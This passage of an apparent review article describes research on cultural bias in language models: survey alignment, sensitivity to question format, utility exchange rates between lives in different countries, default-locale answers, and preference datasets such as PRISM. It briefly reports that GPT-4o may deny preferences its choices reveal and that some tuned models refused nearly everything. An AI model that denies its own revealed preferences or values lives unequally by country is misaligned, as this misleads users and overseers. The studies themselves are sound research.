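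Both DeepSeek models tested stayed closer to the United States than to China under every combination of language and country prompt. GPT-4.1, an American model, came closest to China, with a total difference of 89.25 when the prompt was in Chinese. Naming China in an English prompt generally reduced the total difference from China more than switching to Chinese did, by 30% compared with 15% across all six models. In a second paper, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Luther and Brown found that most of eight models favoured the United States by default and that models had trouble matching China and Japan even with country prompting.

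The first paper compared the models with only two countries, so a model that looks American might be even closer to Britain or Singapore, as Luther and Brown acknowledge. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence the other way, reporting that Western models put values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favour harmony. Both results could be true, since a Chinese model could mention harmony more than American models do and still be closer to American survey answers than to Chinese ones.

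A model's country of origin also explains little of where it falls on the cultural map. Nguyen and Ahmad tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and all of them fell in the self-expression half of the map, as the American models did. But the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions were 4.8 units apart, mostly because the smaller one gave far more secular answers. This gap is twice the largest shift that a change of tone caused in their study.

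### The objection from question format

Differences that large between versions of one model may mean that surveys measure something other than values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that small choices in a survey's design can determine its result. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options and had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an option. Neither change affects a question's meaning, but they often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.114 is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison.

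Other design choices had similar effects. Asking the models to give reasons changed how they rated job applicants' cover letters, and offering a neutral option removed GPT-4o's apparent preference for saving people of some nationalities over others.

Khan and colleagues also question whether results on a few topics reveal anything about the rest. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on Hofstede's dimensions and found that groupings based on only one or two dimensions agreed with the full grouping little better than chance. This was true of both the real countries and the models' imitations of them, which is a reason not to generalise from short questionnaires to a whole culture.

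In the third test, which used country prompting, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from national opinion as countries' opinions were from each other. Automatically optimised prompts reduced the ratio to 1.94. This comparison seems harsh, because a model picks one option per question, while a country's figure presumably averages the answers of thousands of people. Averages tend to lie near the middle of the scale and therefore near each other. Most individual citizens' answers would probably also be further from national opinion than countries' opinions are from each other.

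Nguyen and Ahmad looked for the same problem in the cultural map's ten questions. For each model and question, they added the variation caused by random sampling to the variation caused by rewording, and divided the total by the variation between models. The result exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations (42%), including six of GPT-4o's ten answers. In those cases, researchers can't reliably distinguish a model from the average model with a single run of the survey. The ratio compares noise with differences between models, not between countries, so it doesn't show whether a model is closer to Finland than to Jordan.

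### What the objection leaves standing

Format sensitivity is a serious problem for fine distinctions, such as whether a model is closer to Sweden or to New Zealand. The general Western tilt has been much more consistent across formats. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings and saw no systematic effect from any of them. Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten of their twelve models on the map. These ten came from American, European and Chinese developers, and all fell in the map's self-expression half under neutral prompts. The other two refused too many questions to be placed. Llama 3.1, for instance, refused to rate homosexuality or abortion.

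In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) told five open models to answer as people in 234 occupations. The models answered more traditionally as theologians and more secularly as auditors, but for most occupations their answers stayed in or near the Western part of the map. Khan and colleagues write that their own work does not show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers register their designs in advance and try to overturn their own results.

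Asking a model to state percentages for a population can also reduce the noise. Daryani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which changing the wording hardly affected these percentages, with correlations above 0.96 between the original and reworded versions. However, the percentages measure a model's knowledge of a country, which may be a poor guide to how it answers a user who hasn't mentioned one.

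Stable answers can also be misleading. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for every country clustered near the middle of most scales. A country with average values then looks well matched even if the model has no information about that country. The study therefore adjusts each model's error for how far its answers depart from the global average.

### Testing for a shared pattern of answers

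Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, tests more directly whether answers are just noise. It measures how strongly a group's answers follow one shared pattern. Researchers calculate the correlation between every pair of respondents across all the questions, then find the single factor that accounts for the most agreement. That factor would account for about half of the variation if every pair in a large group had a correlation of 0.5, and for very little if everyone answered at random.

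Each respondent also gets a "competence" score, which measures only how well they fit the shared pattern, so a dissenter who knows the culture intimately would score badly. The consensus answer to a question is the average of everyone's answers, with more weight on respondents who score highly.

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor applied this method to ten countries and 12 subjects from the WVS. For each country, they gave ten models six prompts, producing 60 sets of answers, which they analysed separately from the human answers. The table shows how often the models' consensus answer matched the human one, and how much more of the variation the shared pattern explained among the models than among the people. Each cell gives the average for five ethnically diverse countries, followed by the average for five more homogeneous ones.

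| Subject | Same consensus answer | Extra agreement among models |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% / 80% | 0.17 / 0.18 |
| Corruption | 80% / 88% | 0.23 / 0.12 |
| Science and technology | 36% / 48% | 0.20 / 0.15 |
| Economic values | 28% / 32% | 0.14 / 0.08 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% / 36% | −0.03 / −0.31 |

These results do not look random, since the models agreed with one another more than people did on ten of the 12 subjects in the diverse countries and on eight in the homogeneous countries. On science and economics, the models mostly agreed on answers that differed from the human consensus. On happiness, the models agreed with one another less than people did, especially in the homogeneous countries.

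Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, and some of the others are closely related, so some of the agreement among the models may reflect shared training rather than shared knowledge of a country. The analysis also pools the models and prompts, which could make a model with unstable answers hard to spot.

The models matched human opinion best on religion, as in the study of four prompt types. For Mexico, the models' consensus matched the human one on every religious question. But across the diverse countries, the models agreed with one another about religion more than people did. A model that relied on the consensus for Mexico might offer a religious condolence to a Mexican mourner who would have preferred a secular one.

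## Choice tests of which countries and cultures models favour

Choice tests examine a model's preferences about countries themselves, whereas survey studies compare its opinions with those of people in different countries. Some researchers make a model choose between two countries, or between two outcomes that affect people in different countries. Others ask a question that depends on a place without naming one, and record which place the model supplies. Researchers can run millions of these tests because they don't need to survey people, but the results are harder to relate to users.

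### How researchers turn choices into utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. This format, called forced pairwise choice, rules out the long, diplomatic answers chatbots often give to such questions. It also makes a model answer even when it has no preference.

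When models have no clear preference between two outcomes, they tend to favour one answer letter. GPT-4o leaned toward A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward B, whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, which is called counterbalancing. A model that always replies "A" then counts as choosing each outcome half the time, which is a sensible score for indifference.

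They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats an outcome's utility as a number that varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If both standard deviations are 1, a gap of 1 between the means makes the model choose x 76% of the time, and a gap of 2 makes it choose x 92% of the time. Fitting means finding the values of μ and σ that best reproduce all the recorded choices. The method resembles the Bradley–Terry model that developers use for reward models, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise.

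Utilities describe a model well only if its choices are fairly consistent. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues compared the value GPT-4o placed on lives in different countries, using outcomes that involved different numbers of lives. For each country, they fitted a utility curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same utility as a given number in the other.

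Suppose the curves are U(N) = ln N for country X and U(N) = ln N + 2.3 for country Y. One life in Y has a utility of 2.3, because ln 1 is 0. In X it takes 10 lives to reach 2.3, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The exchange rate is therefore 10 lives in X for one in Y. If Y's slope were 0.8 instead of 1, one life in Y would still equal 10 in X, but 100 lives in Y would equal about 400 in X, a rate of 4 to 1.

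A small slope can also make an exchange rate look extreme. If a is 0.5 for both countries, the same gap of 2.3 gives a rate of about 100 to 1. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore have a very lopsided exchange rate even if its preference between the countries is no stronger than another model's.

By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. It valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. In a similar test on religion, it traded about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. GPT-4o never stated these ratios, and Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences when asked directly.

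The underlying utilities still correlated strongly when the researchers translated or reworded the questions, relabelled the options, or put unrelated programming text before the questions.

### Lives and traits

Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) obtained results in *The silicon gaze* that seem to point the other way. Between March and May 2025 they sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. In a typical question, they asked whether Germany or Brazil is safer, with a hidden instruction to answer with just the name. They used 311 kinds of comparison, on subjects from intelligence to bread, and covered 197 countries as well as some states, cities and neighbourhoods.

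Kerche and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders. A country gained a point if it won both times, lost a point if it lost both times, and otherwise scored zero, so its total could range from −196 to 196. About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. Ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions, such as which country has uglier people, and least common for questions about whole societies, such as political stability. They suspect that preference tuning taught the model to avoid judging individuals.

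The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) summarises the result as systematic favour for wealthier, Western regions. Asked which country is "smarter", ChatGPT placed every high-income country in the top group and most African countries in the lowest. It ranked France first for both artistic people and bread. But it also ranked Costa Rica first for "vibes" and Iran first for poetry, and it rated Brazil and Nigeria highly for music. Kerche and colleagues attribute these exceptions to familiar associations, such as Costa Rica's slogan "pura vida". They interpreted the maps by eye and did not test statistically how closely the rankings follow income or other measures.

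Both results can be true because they concern different judgements. In questions about traits, the model chooses which country has more of some quality and can rely on whatever its training text associates with each name, whereas in questions about lives it chooses the better outcome. A person can believe that Switzerland is safer than Pakistan and still think it more urgent to save lives in Pakistan, perhaps because people there get less help. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o's choices have a similar basis, and a preference for poorer countries can't be the whole explanation, because its choices also placed a higher value on Japanese lives than on American ones.

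The difference between the two models is probably not the reason. Kerche and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini disagreed on only about 3% of choices, although they compared the models on a single question, about which country is friendlier to LGBTQ people. Neither study supports the general claim that GPT-4o favours or disfavours the West.

### The same choice inside a different task

Both studies asked questions without a surrounding task. In practice, models often make these choices as part of a task, such as writing a post about where to travel. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task changes the choice. It reran both studies on a smaller scale with five models, collecting over 1.2 million decisions.

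Each choice appeared in five versions. The "neutral" version was the bare question. The other four began by stating that the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary). The two options came next, followed by an instruction to reason within that piece of writing and then commit to one option. The model had up to 768 tokens for its reasoning. No prompt named the user's country or gave the model a persona, so all five versions elicit default preferences.

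The first experiment used 15 countries, seven from the Global North and eight from the Global South. The models compared them on four subjective traits (better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture) and two objective ones (democracy and life expectancy). Each of the 105 pairs appeared 20 times in each order. The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven world regions, sums of money, and rescued animals.

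For the countries, Trhlik and colleagues made 300 comparisons, covering every pair of contexts for each model and trait. The choices differed significantly in 111 of them (37%), whereas chance would produce about 15. The table shows how the models differed. Its last column shows how much the exchange rates from the second experiment typically changed across the five contexts, as the ratio of the highest value to the lowest.

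| Model | Significant differences between contexts, out of 60 | Median change in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 1.69-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 2.49-fold |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 | 2.33-fold |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 2.15-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 3.68-fold |
| All five | 111 of 300 | 2.47-fold |

Subjective traits changed in 40% of comparisons, but even objective ones changed in 31%. To rule out ordinary noise, the researchers also tested Llama-3.3-70B with reworded prompts and at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's output is). Rewording produced significant differences in 3 of 30 comparisons and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, compared with 22 of 60 when the task changed.

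The task also changed how models ranked the North relative to the South. On subjective traits, the gap between the two groups' average ranks changed by an average of 1.9 places between contexts. All five models leaned more towards the North than their own average with the neutral prompt, and more towards the South when writing a vlog. An audit that uses only bare questions, like the one by Kerche and colleagues, therefore probably measures a model near its most North-leaning.

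Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned toward the Global South on subjective traits. Claude nearly always judged Nigerians cooler than people from any of the other 14 countries, and India's culture more interesting than any other. Claude and GPT-4o-mini both have American developers, so the developer's nationality does not determine the direction of the bias.

### What the change in exchange rates means

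The 2.47-fold figure doesn't show how far GPT-4o's rate of 10 to 1 would move, because GPT-4o was not among the five models and Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate differently from Mazeika and colleagues. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divide one outcome's mean utility by another's. Suppose a Japanese life has a utility of 2, and an American life has a utility of 1 in a news article and 1.5 in a vlog. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.33, a 1.5-fold change. On logarithmic curves with a slope of 0.5, the same shift would cut the rate from 7.4 American lives per Japanese life to 2.7, a 2.7-fold change.

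Comparing the highest and lowest of five values also exaggerates the typical change, because noise alone would make the five differ somewhat. The typical change between pairs of contexts was 1.55-fold. The value of a life measured against a fixed sum of money varied 1.89-fold across the contexts.

The broad order of the outcomes stayed much the same across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. The models still ranked saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above debt. The ranks of extreme world events such as nuclear war hardly changed. The order of the human-life outcomes was less stable, with an average correlation of 0.88, and in Qwen the correlation fell to 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most. The conclusion that these models prefer saving lives to receiving money is therefore fairly safe, but any claim about whose lives they value most is much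 less so.

Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed stable when they placed unrelated programming text before the question. A vlog, however, is relevant to the choice because it has a speaker and an audience. The model may be predicting what a vlogger would say, which would make the vlog a little like a persona. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. This distinction matters little to someone who reads the finished article or watches the vlog.

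### Letting the model pick the place

Forced-choice tests show how a model ranks the countries a researcher offers. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, instead let the model name any place. Their dataset, CROQ, has 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages, covering 66 cultural subjects, such as what values shape family life or what traditional dances exist. The prompt specified no location and told the model to be brief and choose the place itself. A second model then listed the places in each reply, with 98% accuracy on a sample of 264.

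Seven of the eight models usually chose a country where the prompt's language is official, while Command-R did so 43% of the time. The table shows this share for each model, and the number of times each model named Japan when the prompt was not in Japanese or the United States when the prompt was not in English.

| Model | Countries where the prompt's language is official | Japan | United States |
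|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command-R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

Japan leads in five models and the United States in two, and they tie in Gemini. But this way of counting favours Japan, because when the prompt is in English, an answer about the United States is counted in the first column instead of for the United States, while an answer about Japan still counts for Japan. Of Japan's 13,261 mentions, 2,893 came from English prompts. Without the English and Japanese prompts, Japan's lead over the United States shrinks from 39% to 18%, and each country leads in 11 of the remaining 22 languages.

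Japan was still remarkably popular, especially in English, where the models named it 2,893 times in 10,560 answers (27%). All the countries where English is an official language together accounted for 31%. On geography and the economy, the United States ranked above Japan. Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history, and South Korea came third on media and entertainment.

Models gave more local answers in languages with little text on the web. They named a country where the language is official in 83% of answers in Assamese and 79% in Sundanese, compared with 48% in Chinese and 36% in Russian. They also named more different countries in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.84). A user who writes in Assamese is likely to get an answer about India, but this may be because the models learned little else in that language.

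### Questions that leave the country out

CROQ tells the model to choose a place, but users more often forget to mention where they are. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, studied this situation with LocQA, a set of 44 factual questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" They had the questions translated into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 locales, each a country paired with one of its languages. They then checked the replies of 32 models against the resulting 2,156 answers.

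They first measured how often models gave the American answer to questions in the other 11 languages. Some of these answers are right by coincidence. For example, the drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States. They therefore calculated how often a model would give the American answer if it answered for a randomly chosen locale of the prompt's language. Models gave the American answer 50% of the time, compared with an expected 26%. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

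Most of this excess came from answers that were not plainly wrong. In 17.5% of the responses, the model gave the correct local answer but unnecessarily added the American one. In 8.7%, it chose the American answer when the correct answer varies among the places where the language is spoken. For example, 911 as the emergency number in Spanish is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain. In 6.5%, it replaced the local answer with the American one, such as by giving the date of the American constitution when asked in French about "the constitution".

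The second measure compares locales that share a language. In Spanish, models favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali, and in English they underrepresented South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. Locales with more speakers scored higher, but with diminishing returns. Scores rose by an average of 0.19 for each tenfold increase in speakers, where a score of 1 means that a locale's answers appear as often as they should. Population explained only 41% of the variation.

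LocQA and CROQ differ on which foreign country models favour, but they ask different kinds of questions. CROQ asks for an interesting cultural example, and many of those are Japanese. LocQA mostly asks about laws, measurements and institutions. American answers were especially common on its questions about the state, while their excess on leisure and culture was only 7 points.

### Before and after tuning

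Both groups compared pretrained models with their tuned versions. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used English prompts only and measured how evenly each model's answers were spread across countries with normalised entropy, which is 1 if every country comes up equally often and 0 if every answer is the same country. Entropy fell after tuning in seven of the eight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Most tuned models' answers included more countries than before but were more heavily concentrated on Japan and the United States.

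The OLMo developers also release the version of each model after SFT, which makes it possible to see when this happened. In OLMo-2-7B, entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.63 during SFT and then barely moved, ending at 0.64. In OLMo-2-32B, it fell from 0.77 to 0.65 during SFT and then rose to 0.71. SFT caused the largest change in all four OLMo models, which fits the training experiments that found that SFT strongly influences survey opinions. But pretrained models already named the United States and Japan often, so SFT may have amplified an existing preference instead of creating a new one.

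Mor-Lan and colleagues found that tuning raised the excess of American answers in every model family, but usually made models treat locales that share a language more evenly. They argue that both changes have the same cause. A pretrained model tends to give one answer, while a tuned model lists several to be helpful, usually including the United States. Models whose lists grew more after tuning also had larger increases in their American excess, with a correlation of 0.95.

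This explanation also weakens their measure. The expected figure of 26% assumes one answer per question, but a model that lists several has more chances to include the American one. If a model gave two answers, each with an independent 26% chance of matching the American one, at least one would match 45% of the time, close to the observed 50%. Part of the rise after tuning may therefore reflect longer lists rather than a stronger preference for the United States. But longer lists can't explain the responses that gave the American answer in place of the local one.

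Naming the locale in the prompt removes the ambiguity, but models still make some errors. Among models that answered more than 70% of these questions correctly, the more accurate ones gave American answers in a larger share of their errors.

### Favoured countries and the users who live there

A model can favour a country without matching the views of its people. Models often name Japan when asked to choose a country, but Luther and Brown found that they match Japanese survey answers poorly. GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in the United States, yet its default survey answers were close to Finland's. Placing a higher value on Pakistani lives does not make a model's advice about marriage more useful to someone in Lahore.

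The preference tests also lack a human benchmark, because Mazeika and colleagues, Kerche and colleagues, and Trhlik and colleagues did not ask people in different countries to make the same choices. A model that ranks France first for bread might agree with most of the world, including many people in countries it ranks low. Nigerians might or might not agree with Claude's ranking of them as the coolest people. Many users would presumably object to any unequal exchange rate between lives in different countries, even one that favours their own. These tests can therefore show that a model treats countries unequally, but they can't measure its cultural alignment with people in any of them.

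Choice tests give some indication of what users will see. A model that associates intelligence or safety with rich countries may repeat those associations when someone asks where to study or invest. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) looks for such patterns in recommendations of brands and travel destinations. However, the results for different writing tasks suggest that a ranking from bare questions may not hold when the model writes a travel article or a vlog.

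LocQA comes closest to measuring how well a model serves people in a given place, because it has a correct answer for each locale. If a user in Honduras asks in Spanish how much leave the law allows after a death in the family, the rule for Mexico or Spain may be no use to them. The model might know the Honduran rule and give it if the user named the country. But if the user doesn't, and the model answers in fluent Spanish with another country's rule, they have little reason to suspect the error.

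## Studies of what people in different countries prefer and how models influence them

Comparing a model with a national survey only makes sense if people want a chatbot whose answers resemble their own survey answers. Zhang and colleagues question that assumption because such surveys contain no questions about chatbots. Someone who rates the importance of God 10 out of 10 may still want a plain list of productivity tips. So the researchers asked people in five countries to choose between chatbot answers, and gave the same prompts to 21 models.

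### Choosing between answers

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched on race. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast or for advice on electronics for a five-year-old niece. Each participant saw 20 of them, with four answers to each. Participants read everything in their country's main language, except in India, where half chose Hindi and half English.

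Llama-3.3-70B wrote all four answers. One was its default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked it for answers reflecting different values, then picked one from each end of a value dimension and a balanced one in between. In 70% of the sets, the dimension was one of the two on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The rest concerned individualism or gender roles.

A secular-rational or self-expression answer counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices. In every country, scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants.

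The models answered the same prompts in their own words, 20 times each. A judge built on GPT-4o classified each reply by which side of the balanced answer it fell on. In English, nearly all the models' scores were in the secular and self-expression quadrant. Making the models' word choice more random didn't reliably widen the range of values.

### Where the 41% comes from

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers match the preferences of only 41% of people. To calculate this, they took the lowest score that any model had on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. For example, if the lowest model scores were 0.6 and 0.55, a person with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 would count as a match, but a person with 0.7 and 0.4 would not.

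The rule is lenient because the least secular model sets the boundary for all 21, but the scoring is strict. The judge nearly always had to pick a side, so a reply slightly more secular than the balanced answer scored 1, the same as a thoroughly secular one. People could choose the balanced answer and score 0.5. A person who always did so might count as not covered by a model whose replies were only slightly more secular.

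The judge agreed with the researchers' labels for 80–84% of comparisons on traditional versus secular-rational values and 88–91% on survival versus self-expression, depending on the language. The researchers had chosen the answers in these comparisons to be distinct, so the judge may do worse on the models' own replies. A consistent bias in the judge could explain the models' lean, but random mistakes couldn't, because they would pull the scores toward the middle.

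A bigger weakness is how few choices lie behind each person's score. The main analysis left out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, and people chose it often:

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

A typical American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions and chose a non-default answer for five or six. If the prompts split evenly between the dimensions, each score averages about three choices. People who picked at random among the three remaining answers would get scores centered on the middle with a standard deviation of 0.24, so many would land well inside a quadrant. Some of the spread within each country is therefore probably noise, and the 41% might change if each person had made more choices.

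The table also shows that the remaining 59% don't necessarily dislike what models write. Americans chose the default far more often than the 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because it usually leaned toward self-expression, which gave that side two of the four options. Excluding it is a reasonable way to measure which values people prefer, but it removes much of the evidence about whether they like the default.

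### A different lean in Hindi

In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models mostly leaned toward the same values as in English, but with more variation. In Hindi, some of them moved toward traditional and survival values. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B wrote an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, it praised civic engagement and inclusivity in English but stressed free access and saving time in Hindi.

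This doesn't mean the models suit Hindi speakers better. Indian participants' scores were spread out much like everyone else's, so a model that leans toward traditional values in Hindi would leave out a different group of them. The 41% covers only English answers, so it doesn't apply to the Hindi ones.

### Differences between countries and within them

The two dimensions come from differences between countries in the World Values Survey, but they explained little of how countries differed in this study. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. The survey asks about topics such as God and abortion, and a Brazilian and a French person who disagree about those may still like the same travel advice.

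Each country's average covers 3,000 people, so noise in individual scores could hardly hide a large difference between countries, but leaving out the default answer could. Suppose the default always counts as 1 on the self-expression dimension, and all other choices average 0.5 in both the United States and India. The two countries then have identical averages if the default is left out, but the American average is about 0.81 and the Indian one about 0.68 if it is included. The default's popularity itself differs greatly between countries, though it's impossible to tell from the study whether values, translation or taste in style caused the difference.

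*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives more evidence of disagreement within countries. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models to the first prompt in each conversation. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern of disagreement is still informative.

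The models' rankings differed by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. But Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on only 100 people were very noisy, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance.

In the American sample, even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when its answers appeared with other models' answers. People also disagreed about answers to the same question. In one group of near-identical prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

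Kirk and colleagues also simulated choosing a model based on the ratings of 100 white Americans. The chosen model did well for Americans on average, but it left non-white Americans worse off than the model chosen by a representative panel. The theory of pooled preferences predicts the same problem for a reward model, although here the raters were choosing between finished models.

### What people ask for in their own words

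PRISM's participants also wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted all 1,500 statements by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the statements, and every other value appeared in less than a quarter.

People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted expert sources, some wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought models suppressed. Other requests directly conflicted. Of the 15% who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were in favour and 23% were against.

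Preferences differed somewhat by region. Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to ask for truthfulness, and people from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, which included admitting uncertainty. But differences within countries could be about as large. Men were 12.5 points less likely to ask for a friendly or caring model, and people with graduate degrees were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness.

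These regional results are tentative. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale selected the characteristics and tested them on the same data, which makes chance findings more likely. They describe the analysis as exploratory. Two people who sorted the same statements agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The participants were all English-speaking online workers, and only one African country was represented, so the sample probably understates differences between countries.

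Only five people asked for a devout model, but a grieving believer might still accept a condolence that mentions faith. People had a few minutes to write whatever came to mind, and few would have thought of bereavement. Their choices can also differ from their general wishes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations and found two in which the participant preferred the answer with the most factual errors, even though participants generally asked for truth.

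### When every candidate answer leans the same way

Annotators can't choose a traditional answer if none of the candidates is traditional. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens by having models write four answers to each of their prompts, which is the most that annotators normally see.

On average, only 15% of these sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one with survival values. If all prompts were alike, 15% would mean that a model writes a traditional answer about 4% of the time. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would mostly add comparisons between secular answers.

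To address this, they asked one model for all four answers at once and told it that the answers should represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction named no particular values, yet coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

They then tested whether the wider choice affects training. They used PRISM's prompts with three sets of candidate answers: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from one Llama model. A GPT-4o judge acted as the annotator and always picked the answer closest to a given value. After training, the same judge compared the new model's answers with the original model's. The table gives the share of comparisons that the tuned Llama-3.3-70B won, first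 when the judge favoured traditional values and then when it favoured survival values. A result of 50% means training had no effect.

| Method | Independent answers, one model | Original answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 51% / 43% | 52% / 52% | 59% / 53% |
| SFT | 50% / 52% | 54% / 60% | 71% / 78% |
| SFT, then DPO | 50% / 58% | 53% / 60% | 82% / 85% |
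| SFT, then GRPO | 62% / 57% | 59% / 62% | 79% / 88% |

Varied answers from one model worked much better for teaching models values than ordinary answers from 21 models. Across two Llama models, four methods and four values, varied answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was the smaller Llama with examples of survival values in its prompt. Varied answers even helped models learn the secular and self-expression values they already favoured, presumably because the judge was choosing between answers that differed more clearly.

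The comparison is less even for GRPO because Zhang and colleagues often used a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model when the answers were not varied. A weaker penalty made some models refuse nearly everything. But the penalty was the same for independent and varied answers from one model in four of the eight combinations of model and value, and varied answers raised the win rate by at least 6 percentage points in each of those four.

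No people took part in these training tests, and the judge's tastes were perfectly consistent, unlike those of a real pool of annotators. The tests show that a model can learn a preference when the candidate answers differ on it, but they don't show that users would like the resulting model. Showing that would require training on real people's judgements, such as those of native speakers.

### The Community Alignment dataset

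Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, almost all in English. In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, annotators saw three varied answers and Llama's default answer. In later turns, all four answers were varied.

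At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much they disagree. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. A typical annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to tell a lasting preference from a single unusual choice.

The dataset represents some people much better than others. The instructions were in English, so even annotators judging answers in Hindi or Portuguese needed some English. The researchers made subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education. In the American and Indian subsets, about three quarters of annotators had completed a post-secondary degree. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software.

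Its subject matter also has gaps, because the instructions given to Llama for generating the shared prompts excluded politics and mental or emotional health. The shared prompts therefore probably don't include a message like "I'm struggling with a loss", although annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts. Llama also wrote all the answers, so annotators could choose only from the range of values that this one model produced.

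### Writing with a model's suggestions

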